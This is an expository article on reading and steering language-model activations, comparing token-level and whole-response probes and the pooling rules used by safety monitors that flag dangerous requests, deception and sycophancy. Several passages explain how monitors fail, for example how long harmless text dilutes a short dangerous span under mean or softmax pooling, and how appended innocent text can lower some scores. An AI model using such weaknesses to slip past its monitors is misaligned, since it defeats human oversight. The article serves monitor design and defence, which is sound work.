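# Whole-response and token-level features for specifying language model behavior

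## Tokens, activations and the unit of a feature

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in small units called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, sometimes only a punctuation mark or a space, and the model picks each one from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At every token, the model computes a long list of numbers that carries information about the text so far, such as its language, its tone, and often whether a statement in it is true. Developers can read these numbers to detect a behavior such as deception, or change them to make the model behave differently. To do either, they have to decide whether the behavior belongs to the whole response or to particular tokens. For example, politeness seems to belong to an answer as a whole, while a wrong year takes up one or two tokens.

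### What a model computes at each token

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes the basic computation. The model converts a text of m tokens into a table of numbers with one row per token. It uses the last row to score every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token based on those scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model builds the table through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in every row. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used in many experiments, has 32 layers. The row for one token at one layer is a vector called an *activation*, written h_t for token t.

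Much of the work on activations assumes that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of activations. The simplest way to find one is to collect activations from texts that show the concept and from texts that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used this method and four others to find a direction for positive versus negative sentiment from the adjectives in made-up film reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction), compared with less than 0.03 for a random vector. A direction fitted to only 60 English adjectives also gave sensible sentiment readings on the opening of a Harry Potter novel in French.

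A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. In the linear case it gives token t the score

s_t = w·h_t + b,

where w is a direction, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The better the activation lines up with w, the higher this *token score*. Probes are cheap, because the model has already computed the activations in the course of its ordinary work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that spot requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a separate language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs probes of this kind on live versions of Gemini.

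*Steering*, by contrast, uses a direction to change activations. While the model runs, a developer replaces h_t with h_t + v, often at every token the model writes, and everything the model computes afterwards builds on the changed activation. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) considered pairs of responses, one that shows the behavior (activation h⁺) and one that doesn't (h⁻). They proved that the fixed v that minimizes the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² is the average of h⁺ − h⁻, or the difference of means, because the mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them. The theorem doesn't establish what the model will write after steering, but the difference of means also did better than the three other methods tested on all seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. For refusal, the model picked the target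 answer on 90% of multiple-choice questions when steered with the difference of means, compared with 80% when steered with a classifier's weight vector.

Both methods need a concept to start from. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation in two steps, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, write in the standard form:

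f = σ(W_enc h_t + b_enc), ĥ_t = W_dec f + b_dec.

The vector f is much longer than h_t, and σ is a function that sets most of its entries to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ_t close to the original h_t. Each column of W_dec is a direction, so the activation is approximated by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers try to work out what each direction stands for. Calling the entries of f "features" slightly overstates the evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the neutral word "latents" because researchers still have to establish whether the entries match the model's own features.

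### What a single activation can hold

An activation can carry information about earlier tokens as well as its own because of *attention*, the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this in one small model, where attention is the only step that does so. Each token draws on itself and the tokens to its left, while those to its right get a weight of zero. This is usually called causal attention, and it means that h_t depends only on tokens 1 to t.

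At the start of the text this is a severe limit. The first token can attend only to itself and so can summarize nothing; the method in *BOS Summary* (2026) lifts the restriction for that one token, at one layer, precisely so that it can collect information from the prompt. (An early activation may still anticipate what comes later. When Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, forced a forecasting model to answer before it had written any reasoning, it mostly gave the answer it would have settled on anyway.)

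Further along, a token-level feature can be about nearly anything in the text up to that point. The clearest demonstration comes from Tigges and colleagues, who took film reviews that the model Pythia-2.8b classified perfectly and erased the sentiment direction from its activations at every token. Accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Erasing the direction only at the commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas carry no sentiment themselves, so the model must have been storing the sentiment of the preceding words there. In a separate test with short stories about who likes parties, they swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preferences. Swapping at the commas alone shifted the model's prediction by 37%, about as much as swapping at the phrases before them (38%). Punctuation also mattered more relative to the phrases when the question came later. The periods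 that ended the phrases had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the question followed immediately, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text came in between.

Only the final token can draw on the whole text, so many researchers use a *last-token reading*, which takes the activation at that token and ignores the rest. But this activation need not retain the whole text, because training shapes it to predict the next token, and a model can often do that without a full record of what came before. Sarfati and colleagues describe the context in any one activation as "compressed and filtered", and argue for *pooling*, meaning any rule that turns the activations or scores of many tokens into one vector or number.

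In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They checked whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. The average activation over the 128 generated tokens matched the vision model better than the activation at any one of those tokens, including the last. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did not give the same improvement. Activations at early prompt tokens can't reflect the rest of the caption, so including them weakens the signal from later tokens, which is a case of *dilution*.

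Other results point to the same unevenness. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a classifier trying to identify which of several steering vectors had shaped a text did little better than chance on the earliest tokens and much better on later ones. A last-token reading can also fail. For one of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), it distinguishes test prompts from real use at close to chance in most layers. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, translated activations into short descriptions at every position of their transcripts, 4.7 million in all. In documents with a planted malicious instruction, positions within the instruction produced a description of the threat 13 to 66 times as often as positions outside it. Later tokens could have carried that information, but mostly they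 didn't, or not in a form the translation picked up.

### Three choices of unit

Suppose a user asks when Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, and the model replies: "Happy to help! Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, at St Mary's Hospital in London. Do let me know if you'd like to hear more." The whole reply is polite. The date is ten years too late, and if the model's tokenizer splits 1938 into "19" and "38", the only wrong token is "38".

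Building a detector for such errors requires choosing what to label. A *response-level label* marks the entire answer as inaccurate but doesn't show which tokens are wrong. An annotator could instead label a *span*, a run of consecutive tokens such as "in 1938". In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) chose spans and had a language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers. Even spans turned out to be too coarse. In "born in 2002", they point out, perhaps only "02" is wrong. They therefore gradually shifted their probe's training toward requiring only that at least one token in a bad span score high.

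Researchers also have to choose the token positions at which to measure a direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call these positions the detection mask and choose them separately for each behavior. For deception, they built pairs of exchanges in which the model is instructed to be honest in one and deceptive in the other, then begins the same true statement in the same words. In the pair they print, the label applies to the whole 56-token exchange, but they measured only the 7 tokens of the statement, because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would have revealed the label. This works only because causal attention lets the instruction affect the activations of later tokens, so the 7 tokens have different activations in the two versions even though their text is identical.

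The choice of unit also affects what a sparse autoencoder finds. The usual kind learns from one token at a time, and Bhalla and colleagues criticize it for tending to find features like "The" at the start of a sentence. They added a training term that keeps the activations of a fifth of the features similar from one token to the next. Those features tracked the topic of a passage, while the rest tracked grammar. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over a span before passing them to the autoencoder. In a random sample of 1,000 entries from each dictionary, 34.8% of the span-level entries stood for a stable idea that no fixed phrase or punctuation mark could explain, compared with 17.2% for a token-level version trained on the same data. Neither dictionary is more correct, and the span-level one is poorly suited to finding small details such as a wrong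 digit.

Finally, a developer may read or apply a direction at token positions other than the ones that produced it, but this mismatch can hurt performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, ran them over every token and kept the highest score. This separated the classes worse than reading only the last token in every comparison. The paper notes that directions fitted to all the tokens from the start might have worked well, but nobody ran that test. Bajwa and Poesio left their last-token directions out of their steering experiments partly because of the same mismatch, since steering changes every token and those directions come from only one.

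For the penicillin answer, a developer might label the whole answer inaccurate, fit a direction at its final token, and then apply that direction to every token to highlight the mistake. Each step is reasonable, but the highlighting may still fail, because an activation that represents an error earlier in the text needn't align with one that represents an error as it happens. The activation at "38" can reveal that the date is wrong, but steering has to change the activation at "19" or earlier, because the model computes "38" from the activation at "19". These distinctions hardly matter for politeness, since tone can be measured over nearly any stretch of the answer and steering toward courtesy can begin at the first word.

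### What it means to specify a behavior

Specifying a behavior through activations can mean detecting it, steering the model toward or away from it, or training and constraining the model to keep to it, for example by adding a token score to the training loss or capping a feature while the model runs. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. On real conversations that differed in how much was at stake, Bajwa and Poesio's best detector was a logistic-regression probe averaged over tokens. Its AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes conversation scores above a random low-stakes one, was 0.774, compared with 0.737 for the difference of means. But when used for steering at the strongest setting, the difference of means moved the model's yes-or-no judgment of a conversation by 1.34 times the normal gap between the two classes, while the logistic-regression direction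 moved it by 0.32 times that gap. Neither direction changed the model's written output much. A judge's rating of it rose from 1.67 to at most 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

How much the choice of unit matters for a given behavior depends on whether the behavior is *global*, meaning that almost any part of the response shows it, and on what pooling hides. Output language looks like a good candidate for a global behavior. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that language directions worked better when averaged over all tokens than when taken from the last token alone, which fits a property spread over the whole text. It is harder to tell whether format, sentiment and refusal are global, since a refusal may be over within a sentence. Pooling can hide an error in a single token. The penicillin answer has thirty-odd tokens, so the wrong one counts for only about three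 percent of a plain average.

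## Turning token scores into one score for a response

A probe scores every token, but a monitor that blocks or flags responses must make one yes-or-no decision for each response. The rule for combining the token scores into one score can change that decision even when the token scores stay the same.

Suppose a probe gives ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token text a score of +6 and every other token a score of −2. The ten tokens might be the one sentence in a long answer that explains how to do something dangerous. The monitor flags any text whose pooled score is above 0. Two other texts are also useful for testing each pooling rule: a one-million-token text containing the same ten-token sentence, and a harmless 1,000-token text in which one stray token scores +6.

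*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines all the rules below except the moving average. That rule comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who wanted a low-compute way to detect requests for help with bioweapons.

| Rule | Pooled score | Ten-token span in 1,000 tokens | Same span in 1 million tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
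| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n | −1.92 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Last token | s_n | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Maximum | largest s_t | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | largest e_t, where e_t = α s_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1}, e_0 = 0, α = 0.5 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of w consecutive scores, w = 10 | 6 | 6 | −1.2 |
| Softmax weighting | Σ a_t s_t, where a_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(s_u/τ), τ = 1 | 5.74 | −1.77 | 3.99 |

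### Means, maxima and windows

The mean misses the dangerous sentence at both lengths. Even in the shorter text, its ten tokens are only one percent of the total and raise the average by just 0.08. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring that average, because w·(average of h_t) + b equals the average of w·h_t + b. This makes mean probes convenient to train, with one vector per text. Cunningham and colleagues trained their moving-average probe the same way and changed only the rule they applied after training, because noise in long inputs obscured short dangerous passages.

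The last-token row assumes that the final token scores like its neighbors. A real final activation may carry information about the dangerous sentence, but this isn't guaranteed. Cunningham and colleagues tried to make it more likely by appending a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information, then reading the activation at the question's last token. The model's own attention then pools information from the text. In their illustrative figures, this adds 3% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 0.1% for a probe that only reuses existing activations.

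Taking the maximum detects the sentence in a text of any length, since adding harmless tokens can never lower the maximum. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) gives some evidence that this suits the way models represent concepts. For each concept, the experimenters set a threshold that only a chosen fraction of the concept's own tokens exceeded, then checked whether an input's highest-scoring token exceeded it. Detection generally worked best with a fraction of 5–10% and got sharply worse as the fraction grew. So if a concept spans a hundred tokens, perhaps only five or ten of them reliably distinguish it from everything else.

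However, taking the maximum requires a direction that works at individual tokens, and directions fitted at the last token scored individual tokens poorly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, directions fitted to averaged activations and scored with a maximum never beat the last-token reading either.

An exponential moving average is a compromise that mixes each new score with the previous running value, so the influence of older tokens fades. With α = 0.5, it fades quickly. Ten tokens at +6 bring the average close to 6, but the newest token carries half the weight, so the stray token alone trips the monitor. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 0.1. Applied directly to the token scores here, that value would put the stray token at −1.2 and the real span at 3.2, on the correct sides of the threshold.

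One extreme token score can outweigh many ordinary ones unless its contribution is capped. Cunningham and colleagues cap it by first squeezing each token score into the range from 0 to 1. Kramár and colleagues write the same rule with raw scores, so a stray token at +60 would raise the score of even a ten-token window to 4.2.

Choosing the window for a rolling mean requires guessing how long the signal lasts. Kramár and colleagues use windows of 10 tokens, He and colleagues 16, and McKenzie and colleagues 40. On the ten-token sentence, plain averages over those windows peak at 6, 3 and 0. In the longest window, thirty harmless tokens cancel the ten dangerous ones, which is the same dilution problem on a smaller scale.

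He and colleagues add a further step during training, when they average the eight highest-scoring windows. The aim is to require agreement among several pieces of evidence. On the example this gives 2.9. But windows that start one token apart share fifteen of their sixteen tokens, so one sufficiently extreme token can raise all eight. (They also add a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless texts, which should help with this.)

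### Softmax weighting, attention and MultiMax

Softmax weighting averages the token scores but gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. The temperature τ controls how much more. At a very high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the mean, while at a temperature near zero, the result is close to the maximum.

At τ = 1, each dangerous token gets e⁸, or about 2,981, times the weight of a harmless one. In the 1,000-token text, this gives the ten dangerous tokens 97% of the total weight. In the million-token text, harmless tokens outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, so the ten get only 2.9%. The pooled score drops below zero once their share falls under a quarter, which happens when the text reaches about 89,000 tokens.

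*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that whenever scores stay within fixed bounds, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. Here no token can get a weight above e⁸/n.

Lowering the temperature helps, but how low it must be depends on the length of the text. To keep the dangerous sentence above the threshold, τ has to be below about 2.3 at 1,000 tokens and below about 0.77 at one million. McKenzie and colleagues used τ = 5, which would give the 1,000-token text a score of −1.6. This doesn't show that their probe would miss such a sentence, because the result depends on the gap between high and low scores divided by τ, and their probe's scores have their own scale.

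*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports the same pattern for a softmax that had to pick out the right evidence from tables of cards. The fixed temperature that worked best for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and the one that worked best for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competitors grew worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

Taking a hard maximum removes dilution but lets small errors in the scores change which item is picked. In another of the paper's experiments, networks learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. Their scores had small offsets that depended on an item's class, but these did no harm at that size because priorities were rarely close together. In sets of 4,096, the gaps between neighboring priorities were smaller than the offsets, and the same softmax-trained networks picked the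 right item only 36.3% of the time at zero temperature (a hard maximum).

*Attention pooling* separates two things that softmax weighting combines, namely how much a token counts and what it contributes. The probe learns a query vector q for the former and a value vector v for the latter:

S = Σ a_t (v·h_t), a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_u exp(q·h_u).

If q is zero, this is the mean of the values. If q and v both follow the token score, it behaves like softmax weighting. Keeping q and v separate lets a probe use context, but it can also cause errors. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the value was high at the word "jammer", but most of the attention weight was on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

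Attention pooling has the same problem with length. If the values in the example are −2 and +6, the dangerous tokens need an attention score (q·h_t) at least 3.5 higher than the other tokens in a 1,000-token text, and at least 10.4 higher in a million-token text. Training a probe only on short texts does little to teach it the larger gap.

Some designs make a large gap impossible. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) pool activations within each layer using a small scoring gate, whose scores pass through a tanh before the softmax. This keeps the scores between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. With a linear readout of one layer, even a perfect gate would give the 1,000-token example a score of about −1.4. The design may work well for short prompts, where a relevant phrase takes up much of the text, but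 it can't pick out one sentence in a long document.

A probe from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, uses several attention heads, each with its own query and values. It adds a learned term p·t to each attention score, where t is the token's position. As p goes to infinity, the probe reads only the last token. A modest p can have nearly the same effect on a long text. If p = 0.01 and the attention scores are otherwise equal, a token's weight falls by a factor of e for every hundred tokens back, so in a text of 100,000 tokens the probe effectively reads only the last few hundred.

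Kramár and colleagues designed *MultiMax* to get rid of dilution entirely. It replaces each head's softmax with a hard maximum and adds up the results:

S = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t),

where y_t is the output of a small neural network applied to h_t, and v_h is the value vector of head h. A single head that reproduces the token score gives 6 on the worked example at either length. With several heads, each can select a different token, so a mention of a target in one paragraph and a request for malware in another can both add to the score.

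A plain maximum of token scores can't combine evidence this way. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, get the same benefit by pooling vectors before scoring them. Their detector for factual errors computes features at each token, takes the maximum of each feature separately, and applies a linear score to the resulting vector. Suppose one token has features (3, 0), another has (0, 3), and the score is the sum of the features minus 4. Each token alone scores −1, but the pooled vector, (3, 3), scores 2.

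If the weights of those features are learned, some may be negative, and adding text can then lower the score. For example, if the score is the first feature minus the second, a token with features (3, 0) scores 3 alone, but adding a token with features (0, 3) lowers the pooled score to 0. An attacker could exploit this by adding innocent text. Basic MultiMax doesn't have this weakness because it gives every head's maximum a weight of +1, so extra text can't lower the score.

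The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses attention to weight the token scores within each ten-token window, then takes the highest window score. Text outside a window can't dilute that window's score. But attention can give a stray token much more influence than a rolling mean would. If the attention scores equal the token scores, one token at +6 among nine at −2 receives nearly all the weight, and the window scores 5.98 instead of the −1.2 that a rolling mean would give. Whether this happens in practice depends on the learned query vector.

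### Scoring a response while the model writes it

A monitor that can stop a model mid-answer has to update its score after every token. This is easy with most of the rules. The monitor stores a running total and a count for the mean, the highest score so far for the maximum, and the last w scores for a rolling mean.

Softmax weighting and attention look harder, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. He and colleagues describe mean, softmax and attention probes as needing the full exchange before they can make a prediction. As far as computation goes, this isn't so. Kramár and colleagues give an exact update for an attention head. Writing a_t for the attention score and v_t for the value at token t,

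Z_t = Z_{t−1} + exp(a_t), β_t = exp(a_t)/Z_t, A_t = A_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − A_{t−1}).

The pooled score A_t moves a fraction β_t of the way toward the new value, where β_t is the new token's share of the total weight. The probe stores two numbers per head, whatever the length of the text. In practice, it stores the logarithm of Z_t to avoid overflow. Softmax weighting works the same way, with a_t = s_t/τ and v_t = s_t.

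He and colleagues have a better point about training. A probe trained to classify complete exchanges can produce a score after every token, but it wasn't trained to make those scores accurate before the exchange is complete. This matters less for Kramár and colleagues because they monitor only prompts, which are complete before the model starts to answer. The suffix method is also awkward during generation, because the model would have to process the suffix again for each new score.

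Stopping at the first crossing also changes the pooling rule, because a monitor that acts as soon as the running mean exceeds 0 is using the maximum of the running mean over every point it has checked. In the worked example, it catches the dangerous sentence if fewer than 30 harmless tokens come before it and misses it otherwise, even though the mean of the complete text is the same either way. Repeated checks also give harmless texts more chances to cross the threshold.

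Averaging over a window delays detection slightly. When background tokens score −2, a ten-token rolling mean first exceeds 0 at the third dangerous token, and a sixteen-token mean does so at the fifth. This delay is acceptable for a paragraph of instructions, but less so for a password or a phone number.

### How false alarms grow with length

The maximum never overlooks a high score, so it can't overlook a wrong one either. Suppose each token in a harmless text has an independent chance p of scoring above the threshold. The chance that the text trips the monitor is

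1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the false-alarm rate per token, p, is 1 in 100,000, using the maximum token score wrongly flags about 1% of 1,000-token texts and 63% of 100,000-token texts. At one million tokens, a false alarm is nearly certain.

An obvious fix is to raise the threshold with length, and in theory the increase needed is small. Keeping false alarms at 1% for 100,000-token texts requires a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 10 million per token. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold only has to rise from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average.

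The worst false alarms probably come from particular words rather than from the tail of a normal distribution. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe marked a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. Biological terms in legitimate scientific conversations cause the same problem, according to He and colleagues. They partly attribute it to pooling rules that let a few tokens dominate, because it persisted in earlier work that had trained on plenty of harmless text from the field.

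Such errors aren't independent either, since a harmless article about anthrax may use the word thirty times. If false alarms come in groups of ten, the same rate per token affects only about 10% of 100,000-token texts, rather than the 63% expected if they were independent. Fewer texts are affected, but the false alarms fall repeatedly on the same people, such as microbiologists.

Averaging over a window suppresses the stray token because its nine neighbors bring the average down to −1.2. A related rule averages the k highest token scores wherever they occur. Fujikawa and Sato analyze an earlier detector of factual errors that does this. With k = 10, one stray token again gives −1.2. Ten stray tokens scattered over a book would give 6, while no ten-token window would average more than −1.2 if the strays were at least ten tokens apart. A rolling mean relies on real evidence being consecutive,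 so it works less well when that evidence is scattered.

### When averaging is the better rule

Long texts don't always favor the maximum. Suppose that k of the n tokens carry a signal that raises their scores by m, and that every score also contains independent noise with standard deviation s. The signal raises the mean by km/n. Averaging shrinks the noise to s/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean:

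(km/n) / (s/√n) = km / (s√n).

If every token carries the signal, k equals n and the ratio is m√n/s, so even a faint signal becomes clear in a long enough text. If k stays fixed while n grows, the ratio falls toward zero. The mean therefore works when the signal is widespread and fails when k is small compared with √n.

The table compares the rules by the approximate signal strength m at which each one catches half of the texts that contain a signal. In this example, texts have 10,000 tokens with normally distributed noise of size s = 1, and each rule's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of harmless texts.

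| Tokens with the signal (k) | Mean | Maximum | Rolling mean with w = k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 233 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 23 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.023 |

The mean and the maximum break even at around 100 tokens, which is √n. The rolling mean matches or beats both, but it has the advantage of knowing how long the signal is and that its tokens are consecutive. (Its threshold here treats overlapping windows as independent, so it could do slightly better still.)

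*Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) compares two ways to detect a signal, here a raised average, when its location and length are unknown. For every possible interval, both compute a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a signal there would explain the data than noise alone. The *scan* keeps the largest ratio, and the alternative averages them all. The scan is far from optimal for long signals because it uses the same high threshold for every interval, even though a long signal has fewer distinct possible positions.

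*The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) gives the size of the difference. With k consecutive raised values out of n and noise of standard deviation 1, the smallest signal the scan can detect is about √(2 ln n / k), compared with about √(2 ln(n/k) / k) for a version of the average likelihood ratio. With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, these are 0.14 and 0.07. For a single raised value, they are equal. Taking a maximum over windows of many lengths is therefore a reasonable default for short spans, but when the behavior covers a large part of the response, it can miss weak signals that the average likelihood ratio would detect.

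These results assume independent noise, which is doubtful for language models. Neighboring activations are computed from almost the same preceding text, so a probe that is wrong at one token is likely to be wrong at the next. If errors persist in blocks of c tokens, a text of n tokens provides only about n/c independent readings, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean falls to km/(s√(nc)). Averaging over a ten-token window also does little to reduce an error that lasts ten tokens.

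Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the tokens share. For example, a harmless conversation about virology might raise every token's score slightly. If the shared error accounts for only 1% of the noise variance, the standard deviation of the mean over 10,000 tokens is 0.10s rather than 0.01s. That would move the break-even point in the table from about 100 signal tokens to more than 1,600, because the shared error barely affects the maximum.

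### Responses with the same average

Even without noise, the mean discards information that may matter. Suppose a probe for rudeness gives one reply a score of 0.5 at every token, and gives another reply 1 at every token in the first half and 0 at every token in the second. The first reply is curt throughout, while the second is openly rude before it turns polite. Both have a mean of 0.5, so no classifier that takes only the mean as input can separate them.

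A maximum separates them easily, at 0.5 and 1, but it would give the second reply the same score as one that is rude in a single word. Averaging the squares of the scores also works, giving 0.25 and 0.5. *Covariance pooling*, one of the methods that Sarfati and colleagues use, extends this idea to whole activations. It computes

C = (1/n) Σ (Lᵀh_t)(Rᵀh_t)ᵀ,

where L and R are learned matrices that reduce each activation to a few numbers. The entries of C record how strongly those numbers vary together across the text, and a linear readout turns them into a score. With one number per token and L = R, C is just the average square.

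Covariance pooling still ignores order. A reply whose token scores for rudeness alternate between 1 and 0 has the same average square and the same maximum as one that scores 1 throughout its first half and 0 throughout its second. A ten-token rolling mean distinguishes them, because it peaks at 0.5 for the alternating reply and at 1 for the other. But it peaks at 1 both for a reply that starts rude and ends politely and for one that does the reverse. Distinguishing those two requires a rule that uses position, such as the bias in EleutherAI's probe, or token scores that already reflect what came before.

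## How the pooling rules compare on short and long texts

In theory, the mean should do best when the evidence covers much of a text, and a maximum or a short window should do best when it doesn't. Experiments mostly agree, but on short texts the differences are often small and the best rule changes from one experiment to the next. The differences are very large on very long texts. In one experiment, probes trained only on short prompts missed from 0% to 99% of the harmful requests in long ones.

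### What AUROC measures

Most comparisons on short texts use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a probe scores two dangerous texts at 5 and 1, and three harmless ones at 3, 0 and −2. The dangerous text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one dangerous and one harmless text, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

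AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we can use it to compare pooling rules whose scores have different scales. However, it doesn't measure how well any particular threshold works. If a pooling rule added 5 to the score of every long text, the AUROC among long texts would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on short texts might flag all the long ones.

A classifier with a respectable AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did. But with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

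### Conflicting results on short texts

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic requests, using one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on six other datasets that included general chat, medical dialogues and requests involving software tools. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean performed best, with similar scores. Attention scored highest on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95, and softmax weighting scored slightly higher than attention on the test data. The last-token reading did poorly throughout. The maximum and the rolling mean did almost as well as the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words determine the stakes there.

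They say this is because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, and only the three leading rules use every token. But the final activation can also draw on every token, so it more likely doesn't retain enough information about the stakes.

Bajwa and Poesio got the same ordering with an 8-billion-parameter model. On real conversations, the two last-token probes had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.687, at least 0.05 below all three probes that used every token. But the same procedure gave the opposite result for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In one training example, a self-described geography professor places Bishkek in Germany, and the model's two possible replies are identical until they name Germany or Kyrgyzstan. On similar exchanges about arithmetic, the difference of means at the last token had the best AUROC, 0.879, and both mean-pooled probes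 came last.

Dilution matters even in a reply of a dozen tokens. The attention probe performed better because it could learn which tokens to weight more heavily. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer.

However, every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, while only 29% of the candid replies in the training data do. A probe that detected only agreement would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.855 on such data (0.71 for the pairs it gets right, plus half of 0.29 for the ties). If the arithmetic exchanges contain a similar share of honest agreements, 0.879 is only a little better. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut. The result is good evidence about where the replies differ, but weaker evidence that the last token identifies sycophancy.

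*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares the pooling rules on true and false answers and on restaurant and business reviews, using three models. This table shows the AUROC of the last-token reading and how much it changes under another rule.

| Concept | Last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | 0.957 to 0.969 | −0.051 to −0.101 | −0.007 to −0.016 |
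| Sentiment | 0.968 to 0.983 | −0.043 to −0.078 | +0.006 to +0.015 |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, two of the three small losses for truthfulness were statistically significant, but the gains for sentiment weren't. That pattern makes sense if reviewers express their opinion throughout a review, while the truth of an answer becomes clear only near its end.

The large losses for the maximum are harder to interpret because of the mismatch described earlier. The experimenters fitted a new direction for the mean but reused the last-token direction for the maximum. Activations in the middle of a text have a different average and spread from those at the last token, and this alone may be enough to make the direction fail there.

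Max pooling did much better when researchers trained the probe on max-pooled activations. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) classified single sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. They reduced each layer's activations to one vector before training, so the probe was trained on the same kind of input that it later scored. The last token worked best for environmental sentences (95.1% accuracy), and max pooling worked best for social (92.2%) and governance (86.4%) sentences.

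I would be a mistake to read much into which rule won for which topic.

The experimenters placed each sentence in a prompt that asked about the topic. Changing the prompt's wording changed the last-token probe's accuracy on governance by three to five points.

In a second, more informative test, Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with a varying number of relevant sentences and checked whether the score rose with that number. Across the models and topics, the rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean-pooled probes and 0.61 to 0.89 for probes using whichever rule did best on single sentences in the validation data. So the best rule for deciding whether a text contains something isn't necessarily the best for measuring how much of it there is, because each added relevant sentence raises the mean but may hardly change the maximum after the first.

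Attention pooling can imitate the mean or concentrate on a few tokens, but the probe has to learn which to do from examples. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, would label a response unsafe. They used 600 training examples per dataset and responses of at most 800 tokens. Attention pooling did worse than the mean. On one dataset, it was close to the mean on short responses but well behind on long ones, even after they gave the rarer class more weight in training.

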